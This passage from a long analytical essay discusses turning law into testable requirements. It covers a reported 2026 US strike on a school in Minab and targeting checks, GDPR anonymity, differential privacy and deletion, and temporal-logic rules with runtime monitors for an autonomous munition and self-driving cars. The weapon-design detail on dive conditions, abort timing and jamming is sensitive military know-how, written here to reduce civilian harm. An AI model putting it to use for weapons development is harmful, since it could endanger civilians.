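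Other precautions concern information, such as checking how old a photograph is and whether anyone has compared it with another source. Testers can usually find these facts in records. "Feasible" still needs interpretation, but the army can write down which steps it considers feasible in planned strikes and in emergencies, then test whether its staff and software take those steps. A strike in 2026 suggests that a lot can depend on such checks.

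### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts are slightly higher.

Strong public evidence points to the United States. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Several outlets have also cited US officials confirming the country's role. President Trump initially blamed Iran without giving evidence. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran rejected the possibility that an attack on the neighbouring military site hit the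 school by accident. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the building, and found reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The reasons for the strike are less certain. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so this account relies on press reports, which draw largely on unnamed officials. A preliminary inquiry found that the building had once been part of the adjacent base, according to The New York Times, which FlowingData quotes. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

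CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It also reports that some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as another reported cause.

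The evidence does not fully support that headline. The sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and outdated records can mislead people even when they use no software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign, but this does not establish that Maven proposed this building as a target. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

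Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

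If the reports are right, the missile flew where its operators sent it, and Maven may have met every requirement written for it. Staff thought the software would find old data, and the supplier thought someone else was responsible for doing so. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. He also said that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

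### Limits on the age of information

An army could apply expiry times to the records behind judgements about status, as well as to the judgements themselves: "The system shall not submit a fixed target for approval unless an analyst has compared its record with an image taken in the past 30 days." The 30 days have to run from the date of the image. If they ran from the last change to the record, correcting a spelling would make a ten-year-old observation look new. Neera Bali, the chief of staff of an Indian research foundation, proposes a similar rule in *When algorithms decide and children die*.

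The list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites needs its own age limit because an old copy omits sites that opened recently, such as a school that opened last year, whereas an old target list includes buildings that should have been removed. Testers can take 50 buildings that changed from military to civilian use in the past decade, load their old records, and count how many the system blocks as targets. The sample should include buildings that look almost the same from the outside, since a new photograph may not reveal their change of use.

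The obvious objection to this check is the workload. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 records takes 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. That is a heavy burden in the middle of a battle, but an army that plans the opening day of a war can do much of the work in the preceding weeks. It would struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible. Troops who call for support under fire may need a shorter procedure, and the requirement should specify who may use it.

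### A second source

A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If two sources each have a 5% chance of wrongly describing a school as a barracks, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If both copied the description from the same old database, the chance that both are wrong is still 5%. Staff should therefore be required to trace each source back to an observation, such as a photograph or a person who visited the site, and to count two reports of the same observation as one source.

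The sources also have to reach the person who decides. For Minab, the important source reportedly existed but was stored in the wrong place. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators identified an analyst's note that was missed and systems that were not connected as the two central failures. To test for this, testers can enter a dummy note, such as "this building is now a clinic", in every system where analysts record changes, and check whether the target goes on hold within 24 hours. The hold should last until a named person resolves the conflict. For a building that appears to be a school, the presumption in Article 52(3) supports holding the target by default.

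An enemy may also fake a source. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes that a commander should need more confidence that an image is authentic as expected civilian harm rises. Its default probabilities are 0.95 for an attack in a populated area, 0.85 in an uninhabited one, and 0.70 for reversible measures that don't use physical force. The idea fits Article 57, although the treaty contains none of these numbers and another team could defend different ones. An authenticity check also doesn't replace the age limit, because a genuine photograph of the Minab site from before the building became a school would pass.

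### A last check before release

Information can become outdated between approval and impact. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 km at 880 km/h takes about 68 minutes, so a check at launch is more than an hour old when the missile hits. An army can't meet its duty to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful unless someone can find out that it is.

The requirement could be that an operator views a current image no more than ten minutes before release, and again during the flight if the weapon can still be diverted. For the munition, a separate drone could watch the square during the half-hour search. Testers can introduce a change, such as a line of buses arriving near the radar, and check whether the operator receives the image in time and whether the recall works. Separate tests of human supervision would check whether the operator has enough time and attention to notice the buses.

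A live image would not correct every mistake. Children in a playground are easy to recognise, but a clinic with its patients indoors may look like any other building. The last check is best at detecting people who have arrived recently, and it depends on the earlier checks to identify the building.

### A search for less harmful options

To meet the duty to minimise civilian harm, an army can require its planning software to compare several options whenever it predicts any civilian casualties, such as a smaller warhead, a different angle of attack, a delayed fuse, a different time, or another target that offers a similar military advantage. A commander who rejects a less harmful option has to record why.

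Testers can write test cases in which one option is plainly better. Suppose a large bomb and a small one have the same chance of destroying a radar and pose the same risk to the crew, but the large bomb is expected to cause nine casualties and the small one two. The software fails if it ranks the large bomb first or doesn't show the small one. Testers can know the right answer without agreement about what the radar is worth, even though the experts in Statman's experiment might disagree about whether either strike was proportionate.

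If the small bomb has an 80% chance of success and the large one 95%, the commander has to decide whether the extra 15 percentage points justify seven more casualties, which again requires valuing the advantage. Testers can still check that the software displays both figures. They should also look for options that the software leaves out. A planner who asks only for strikes in the next hour will never see that waiting until night would cut the expected casualties at the bus station from five to 0.4.

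Even a complete search can lead to an unlawful strike. The least harmful available attack on the supply truck may kill eight people, which could be excessive for an empty truck, so the software always has to include the option of not attacking.

All these estimates need to be checked against what happened. Lewis argues that an army that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. The requirement might be that, within 30 days of each strike, someone outside the unit that planned it compares the estimated casualties with the best available count, which should draw on reports from hospitals and residents. Aerial images alone aren't enough because they rarely show who was inside a collapsed building.

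## Requirements from data protection law

Data protection law regulates deadlines, logs and the deletion of records, so engineers can turn more of it into requirements than of international humanitarian law (IHL). But it also contains standards as open as "excessive". Researchers have written mathematical definitions for two of its terms, "singling out" and "deletion".

### Which law applies

The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. *Algorithms that remember* explains that this includes phone numbers, but also browser fingerprints and smart meter readings. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

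A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police and prosecutors use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police force's payroll still comes under the GDPR, because paying staff isn't law enforcement.

Neither law covers activities outside the scope of EU law, such as safeguarding national security, and the GDPR also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The EU Court of Justice reads these exclusions narrowly, and in 2021 it held that an activity doesn't fall outside the GDPR merely because a public authority carries it out. The GDPR therefore probably covers a defence ministry's software for hiring civilian clerks, although it doesn't cover an army's target files.

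The example for this law is a benefits office that uses a model to predict which claims are fraudulent.

### Duties that are easy or hard to test

The GDPR lets the office keep personal data no longer than necessary but does not specify a period. Once the office has chosen one, such as five years after the last payment, a tester can easily search for records kept longer. Whether five years is the right period is a legal question.

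Access logging is easy to test. Under Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, automated police systems must log when and why a record was consulted and, as far as possible, by whom. A tester can open a fictitious suspect's file from a known account and check for the matching log entry. The entry will show the reason the officer gave, but not whether it was true.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted, and the controller normally has one month to act on a request. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that regulators issue a penalty over this right once every nine days, and that computer scientists typically react to it by asking "Isn't it just deletion?" The controller may refuse a request if it needs the data for a legal obligation or a public task, so a test has to include requests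 it should refuse. Data also gets copied, and *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) argues that deletion must reach everything derived from the record. It notes that people who delete their Facebook data get no proof that Facebook has deleted it. A tester can create a claimant with an invented surname, request deletion, and a month later search for the surname in backups, spreadsheets and the supplier's systems.

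Other duties are much harder to test. Data minimisation limits the office to data that is "necessary" for its purpose. Engineers can measure a field's effect by retraining the model without it. But if the model detects 820 of 1,000 known frauds with the claimant's postcode and 815 without it, somebody still has to decide whether detecting five more frauds makes the postcode necessary.

The GDPR requires fairness but does not specify how to measure it, and plausible measures often conflict. Suppose a model flags suspected fraud in two districts with 1,000 claimants each, where 10% of claims in the first are fraudulent and 2% in the second. In both districts, it catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, which satisfies one measure of fairness, equal error rates. But the share of flags that are wrong differs. In the first district the model flags 80 frauds and 45 honest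 people, so 36% of flags are wrong. In the second it flags 16 frauds and 49 honest people, so 75% are wrong. Making those percentages equal while still catching 80% of frauds in both districts would require different error rates for honest people.

"Legitimate interest" is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A controller that relies on it must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned, but as with proportionality, the two have no common unit. Public authorities can't rely on this ground for their official tasks, but the company that trains the office's model might. A tester can confirm that the company wrote an assessment and check its facts, but can't measure whether the balance was right.

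### Singling out a person

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so if the office can show that its claims data is anonymous, it can publish the data freely. Under Recital 26, data is anonymous if no one can identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". Cohen and Nissim (2019) defined "singling out" mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*.

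In their model, an attacker studies what the office has published and writes a description, such as "born on 15 March". The description isolates somebody if it fits exactly one person in the original file. No method of publishing data could guarantee that an attacker never isolates anyone, because guessing often works. In a file of 365 random people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time, even if the office publishes nothing.

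A guess is less likely to work if the description is very specific. If it fits a share *w* of the population and the file contains *n* people, the chance that it isolates someone is *nw*(1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a description that fits one person in a million, such as a vegan concert pianist who was born on 15 March and speaks Dutch, the chance in a file of 365 is about 0.04%. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time with descriptions like that must have learned something from the release. Cohen and Nissim call a method of release secure against "predicate singling out" if no attacker can use its output to isolate people significantly more often than guesses of the same specificity would. (A predicate is a description that is either true or false of each person.)

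They then tested two common methods against the definition. Under *k*-anonymity, an organisation blurs the records until each one looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose *k* is 10, and the published table shows ten people aged 30 to 34 in one village with the same rare diagnosis. The attacker adds a condition that about one person in ten meets, such as being born on the 7th, 17th or 27th of a month. The combined description fits exactly one of the ten with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Hardly anyone in the country would fit it by chance, so guessing without the table would almost never work. *k*-anonymity therefore fails the test, while differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, passes.

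The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU regulators' advisory body, had concluded that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not". Cohen and Nissim object that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis to support these conclusions, though they accept that the same legal text could support a different definition. In the village example, the table gave the attacker most of the information needed, which favours their view. One could still argue for the Working Party that the table revealed a group of ten and the attacker guessed the rest, and a court could interpret the law more narrowly than Cohen and Nissim do.

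Passing this test doesn't make data anonymous. Someone may still link records to another source or infer facts about a person, and the definition assumes that the people in the file are a random sample. Two releases that each pass the test can also fail it when combined. In one of Cohen and Nissim's examples, the first release is a secret key computed from the data, and the second is one person's record encrypted with that key. Neither release reveals the record by itself, but anyone who has both can read it. A tester therefore needs to know everything the office has already published.

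### Differential privacy and its missing number

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Take any two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs. A method *M* is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small epsilon means that the output would have been almost as likely without that person's data. Delta allows a small exception and is zero in the strictest version.

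This limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the data. Revealing membership can itself harm someone, for example if the file contains only people under investigation for fraud. Let *S* be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to flag a person as a member. If epsilon is 1, delta is 0, and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the attacker can correctly flag at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. An attacker who checks 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would then flag about 10 non-members and at most about 27 members.

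The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it weakens quickly as epsilon rises. At an epsilon of 3 the attacker could flag up to 20% of members, and at 5 more than 99%. Real attacks may flag far fewer members than these limits allow. Epsilons also add up across releases, so 12 monthly releases with an epsilon of 1 each may carry only as strong a guarantee as one release with an epsilon of 12.

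No statute sets a value for epsilon, partly because the GDPR's drafters wanted it to be technology-neutral and partly because the right value depends on what the data is for. To publish a count with an epsilon of 0.1, the office would typically add or subtract about 10. That would barely affect a national total of 100,000, but it would make the figure for a village with 12 claimants useless. Choosing epsilon means deciding how much risk claimants should bear in exchange for better statistics. Legislators have left that decision to others, as they did with what counts as "appropriate" accuracy for high-risk AI.

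*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-226, doesn't prescribe a universal value for epsilon either. It advises evaluators to consider epsilon together with the unit of privacy, the correctness of the software, the parties that people have to trust, and the security of the raw data. The unit matters because a method might protect each payment instead of each person. If epsilon is 1 per payment, a claimant who receives 12 payments has a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 12. A requirement should therefore state what epsilon protects, over what period, and across which releases.

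### Deletion and trained models

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan's *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) starts from the idea that, after deletion, everything should be as if the organisation had never received the data. Its definition of compliance compares two scenarios. In one, a person gives the organisation data and later has it deleted. In the other, the person never contacts the organisation. The organisation complies if nobody could tell the two apart afterwards, even by inspecting its entire memory and everything that other people had received from it.

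An honest attempt to erase a record can still fail if the database leaves a gap where the record was, because an inspector can tell that something used to be there. Storing data so that its layout depends only on the database's current contents avoids this. For several simple systems, the paper gives designs that provably meet the definition.

The definition is stricter than the law in one respect. An internet forum fails the definition if it shows a comment to readers, because they will have seen the comment before it is deleted. Under the GDPR, a controller that has made data public need only take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the deletion request. Aloni Cohen and three colleagues, including Vasudevan, later proposed a looser definition, "deletion-as-control", which lets an organisation use data freely before the request and restricts what it can do afterwards. Both definitions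 are precise, but mathematics can't determine which one Article 17 requires.

Machine learning makes deletion harder because a model may retain traces of the records it learned from. If a claimant's record was used to train the fraud model, the clearest standard for deleting it is that the office could have obtained the resulting model by training without it. Retraining from scratch meets this standard but takes a lot of computation. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a smaller model on each, and combining their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one record requires retraining on only a twentieth of the data. This helps less when there are many requests. If 1,000 claimants a year obtain deletion and the office processes them monthly, each batch of about 83 records will affect nearly all 20 parts, and the office will have to retrain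 almost everything.

Methods that take less computation than retraining adjust the existing model to reduce a record's influence. A tester can then attempt membership inference on the deleted record, but if the attack fails, the record's influence may be gone or the attack may have been weak. In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues pointed out that training on different data can produce the same model, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone that a record played no part. The proof has to come from the training process, so in practice a requirement to remove a record's influence becomes a requirement on that process, such as keeping a log of the records used in each run. An auditor can spot-check the log by repeating parts of the training.

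### Legal tests that depend on context

Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, when an AI model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) answered that regulators must judge each case individually. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data by querying it, is "insignificant", considering the means people are reasonably likely to use. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that regulators should consider singling out, linking and inference. The opinion sets no numerical threshold. The office's fraud model might therefore be anonymous while it runs on a locked server that limits queries, but not after somebody publishes its parameters.

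The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The case followed the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) explains that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB invited their comments and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The SRB could match the codes to names, but Deloitte could not.

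Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes the ruling. The court held that the comments in the case related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the circumstances. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* adds that these include whether the recipient can reasonably identify them. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that Deloitte, the recipient, could not.

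This approach fits poorly with the mathematical definitions. The review *Anonymization* explains that differential privacy treats privacy as a property of the method, wherever it is used, while the law treats anonymity as a property of the data, often judged in context. A tester applying the legal standard has to specify who holds the data and what else they know. *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility* similarly estimated the risk of re-identifying a patient in French medical data at several levels of prior knowledge, from knowing only that the patient had breast cancer to knowing that it was caught early and treated with surgery. A requirement written this way needs a new test whenever the data goes to a new recipient.

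The legal definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition and let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, stops being personal. EU regulators objected that the Commission shouldn't decide this because it affects the scope of the law, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler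 compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would also introduce an Article 88bis, which would automatically presume a legitimate interest when companies use personal data to train or run AI. If so, the legitimate interest assessment would be much easier to test because it would have little left to cover. The member states say they have kept appropriate safeguards, but noyb replies that these duties would apply anyway. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament still had no position in late October. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in Parliament's largest group has paused its negotiations.

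### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person must still have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The Law Enforcement Directive has a similar rule for police.

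Courts have been reluctant to let controllers avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "confirm" on every refusal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because it could show little more than symbolic human involvement.

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to disclose the details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in people's protection,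 because the lender usually can't explain the score and the company that can would have no duty to do so.

By the same reasoning, the benefits office's fraud score may itself count as a decision, even though officials make the final choice. Testers can investigate whether the office "draws strongly" on the score. If officials refuse 97 of every 100 claims that the model flags, they may be deferring to it, or the model may be right. Experiments with deliberately wrong flags can distinguish these explanations. The Court didn't specify how much influence is too much, so the office would have to set a figure and defend it.

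A later ruling is easier to turn into a requirement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a controller could explain how different data would have changed the result. A tester can check such an explanation. If a refusal letter says the claimant would have qualified with savings €2,000 lower, the tester changes only that figure, runs the system again and sees whether it approves the claim.

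The Commission's Omnibus proposal would also have rewritten Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal instead lists the cases in which automated decisions are permitted, and would allow those necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change.

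### What a mathematical definition can do

Cohen and Nissim offer their definition only as a necessary condition. No one can credibly claim that a method anonymises data if it fails the definition, but meeting it may still not be good enough. Even so, the definition was sufficient to challenge regulators' guidance on *k*-anonymity. It also exposed questions that the legal text had left unanswered, such as how often an attacker could have succeeded by guessing.

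Singling out suits a formal definition because an attacker either manages to do it or doesn't. "Legitimate interest" and "excessive" depend on a judgement about whether one thing is worth another, so a formula for them could only restate somebody's judgement. IHL also has some terms that are easier to formalise, such as Article 51's ban on attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military objective. Engineers could require, as a minimum, that the radar-hunting munition select a far larger share of the radars it meets than of the civilian vehicles. An army wouldn't need to agree on an acceptable error rate before rejecting a munition that failed this test.

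## Writing legal rules in formal logic

Some of the munition's requirements are exact enough to write as formal specifications, which are statements in logic or mathematics that software can use to check a design or a recorded run. The limits on area and duration are good candidates because, at any moment, the munition is either within its permitted square and half-hour limit or it isn't.

### One rule in words and symbols

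Take the rule that at all times, if the munition begins a dive, then its software has confirmed the target as a listed type, the target lies inside the square, the 30 minutes have not run out, and no abort order stands. In symbols:

G (*dive* → (*listed* ∧ *inside* ∧ *unexpired* ∧ ¬*abort*))

The words in italics are atoms, which are true or false at each moment. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". G, for "globally", comes from temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means that the part in brackets must hold at every moment of the flight, so a single dive while an abort order is in force breaks the rule.

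A munition that never dives or that crashes on launch satisfies this rule, so the army needs a separate requirement on how many radars the munition hits.

Other operators look forwards or backwards. F means "now or at some later moment", and O means "now or at some earlier moment". Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to them. The requirement that the munition break off within two seconds of a recall signal might become:

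G (*recall* → F≤2 ¬*diving*)

This looks right, but a munition that pulled up for a tenth of a second and then resumed its dive would satisfy it. The engineer has to write:

G (*recall* → F≤2 G ¬*diving*)

Now the munition must, within two seconds, reach a moment from which it never dives again.

People often miss such mistakes. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an experiment in which 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the specifications they saw, so they did better on correct ones than on faulty ones. A lawyer's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula matches the law. It would be better to give the lawyer descriptions of flights, including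 the one with the brief pull-up, ask which should fail, and compare the answers with what the formula accepts.

### Proving the rule for a design

Model checking can prove that a design can never break such a rule. Engineers first describe the munition's controller as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A controller with three modes (searching, diving and disarmed) that tracks the four true-or-false facts to the right of the arrow would have 3 × 2⁴, or 48, possible states. The model checker follows every possible sequence of steps from the launch state and checks whether any of them breaks the rule. If none does, the rule holds for every flight the model allows, whereas trial flights test only some of them.

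If the design can break the rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. For instance, the controller might check all four facts, spend one cycle calculating a path, and then dive. In the counterexample, a recall signal would arrive during the calculation. If the cycle lasts 0.05 seconds and the recall comes at a random moment in the half hour, this will happen about once in 36,000 flights, so trials would almost certainly miss it. The engineers can fix the design by having the controller check the facts again at the moment of the dive, then rerun the proof.

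Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 more would raise it from 48 to about 50 million. Engineers therefore simplify, for example by replacing the munition's exact position with the single fact *inside*. The proof covers only the simplified model. The munition can still break the rule if a programmer implements the design wrongly or the real clock restarts after a power cut, so testers still have to cut the power and fly the munition along the edge of the square.

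### Enforcing the rule in flight

A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. Leucker explains that in its simplest form, the monitor reports whether the current run satisfies a given property, and that the system can also react when the run doesn't. On the munition, the monitor could be a small separate program that intercepts every dive command before it reaches the flight controls and blocks it if any of the four facts is false. This works even if the targeting software is a neural network too complicated for anyone to model.

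A monitor, however, has to act before a violation. It can block a dive that would break the first rule, but it can't detect a breach of the recall rule until the two seconds are over. The designers therefore need an earlier trigger. For example, the monitor could disable the warhead if the munition is still diving 1.5 seconds after the recall.

Researchers have built monitors of this kind for cars. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes one that they added to two versions of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The monitor measures how close a planned path comes to breaking a rule and alters the path if a violation is likely. For example, stopping two metres before a line might score +2, and stopping one metre beyond it might score −1. On a benchmark of violations of Chinese traffic law, the monitor significantly improved Apollo's compliance with little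 extra computation. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, tried in a real car, that repairs only the part of a path that would break a rule. Planning a new path each time takes more computation, and Lin and colleagues warn that frequent changes of plan may confuse other drivers.

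Designers of a munition need to specify a safe way for it to fail as well as the rule it must follow. A car can usually slow down when it is about to break a rule, but a munition that aborts its attack 50 metres above a road will still land somewhere.

### Where the proof stops

The model checker takes *listed* as given, but on the real munition its value comes from a recogniser trained on images and radar signals. The proof establishes that the munition never dives at a vehicle unless the recogniser has classified it as a listed radar. If each of the 99 false alarms in the earlier campaign led to a dive at a civilian vehicle, every dive would satisfy the rule, and an auditor who checked the logs against the formula would find no violations. A monitor that read the same recogniser's output would also have approved every dive. A monitor with its own sensor might catch some of the errors, but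 it would take trials to find out how many.

The other facts have similar weaknesses. An enemy can falsify the satellite signals behind *inside*. If jamming blocks the operator's abort order, *abort* stays false on board the munition. The engineers could have the operator's station send a signal every second and allow a dive only if the munition has received one in the last three seconds:

G (*dive* → O≤3 *link*)

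An enemy could then stop the weapon just by jamming it, which the army may not accept. Writing the formula at least forces the army to decide what the weapon should do when nobody can communicate with it.

The proof and the trials therefore need to cover different parts of the system. In a 2022 position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose statistical tests for the parts that perceive and predict, and formal and legal verification for the parts that apply rules. For the munition, a proof might show that it dives only at vehicles the recogniser classifies as radars. Trials might show that the recogniser mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for radars under the trial conditions, an error rate that no proof about the controller can reduce.

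### Traffic law as the most developed example

Formalisation is most advanced for road traffic, where the rules are public and recordings are plentiful. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) wrote traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They started with abstract rules, precisely defined vague terms such as "safe distance", and then used the proof assistant to generate code for a compliance monitor.

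Three years later, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized a set of rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They took the rules from the national traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise everyday language so lawyers could check it, then defined its terms mathematically and combined them in a formula.

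German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The researchers turned this into a minimum distance:

*d* = *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c* + *vt*

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the car behind and the vehicle ahead, *b* and *c* are how hard each can brake, and *t* is the reaction time of the car behind. The first term is the braking distance of the car behind, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is the distance the car behind travels before it starts braking.

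The result depends heavily on the reaction time, *t*. The researchers used 0.3 seconds, with braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. If both are travelling at 130 km/h, the minimum distance is about 14 metres. A reaction time of one second would make it 39 metres. The rule of thumb taught in German driving schools, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 65 metres. The formula is equally precise for any value of *t*, so a court can't infer the right value from its precision.

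The rule also needs an exception for a driver who cuts in and suddenly makes the gap too small. The car behind then has three seconds to restore the distance. In the formula, the duty applies only if nobody has just cut in:

G ((*same lane* ∧ *ahead* ∧ ¬*recent cut-in*) → *safe distance*)

The atom *recent cut-in* is shorthand for a longer expression that uses O to look back three seconds.

The researchers then checked the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. They found that 62.92% of the vehicles always kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. Either most drivers break the law within seconds, or the formulas are stricter than the law that police and courts apply. The recordings don't show which, but traffic judges could watch a sample of the flagged clips and decide which drivers they would find at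 fault. On some rules, such as the ban on reversing, compliance was 100% because nobody in the recordings tried to reverse. The formula therefore raised no false alarms, but the recordings didn't test whether it would catch a driver who reversed.

In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They chose three seconds as the time a car must stand still at a stop sign. About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most never passed a stop sign and so satisfied it automatically. The rate among drivers who faced the sign must have been much lower. Some rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. The formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists, hand signals from police officers and blocked views, all of which are common at real junctions.

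Carmakers have been slower to adopt the approach than researchers. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for typically scattering traffic rules across a vehicle's software, often only implicitly. They want the rules kept in one explicit, central set and formal methods used to ensure compliance. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a method for translating the text of traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog, and *MakSafe* (2026) proposes a framework for specifying safety rules and checking compliance with them.

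### Exceptions and conflicting duties

The rule about cutting in has one exception, which fits into a single formula. Legal rules often have exceptions to their exceptions, as the rule protecting civilians does. Lawyers add these exceptions one at a time, and rewriting one long formula for each addition makes mistakes more likely.

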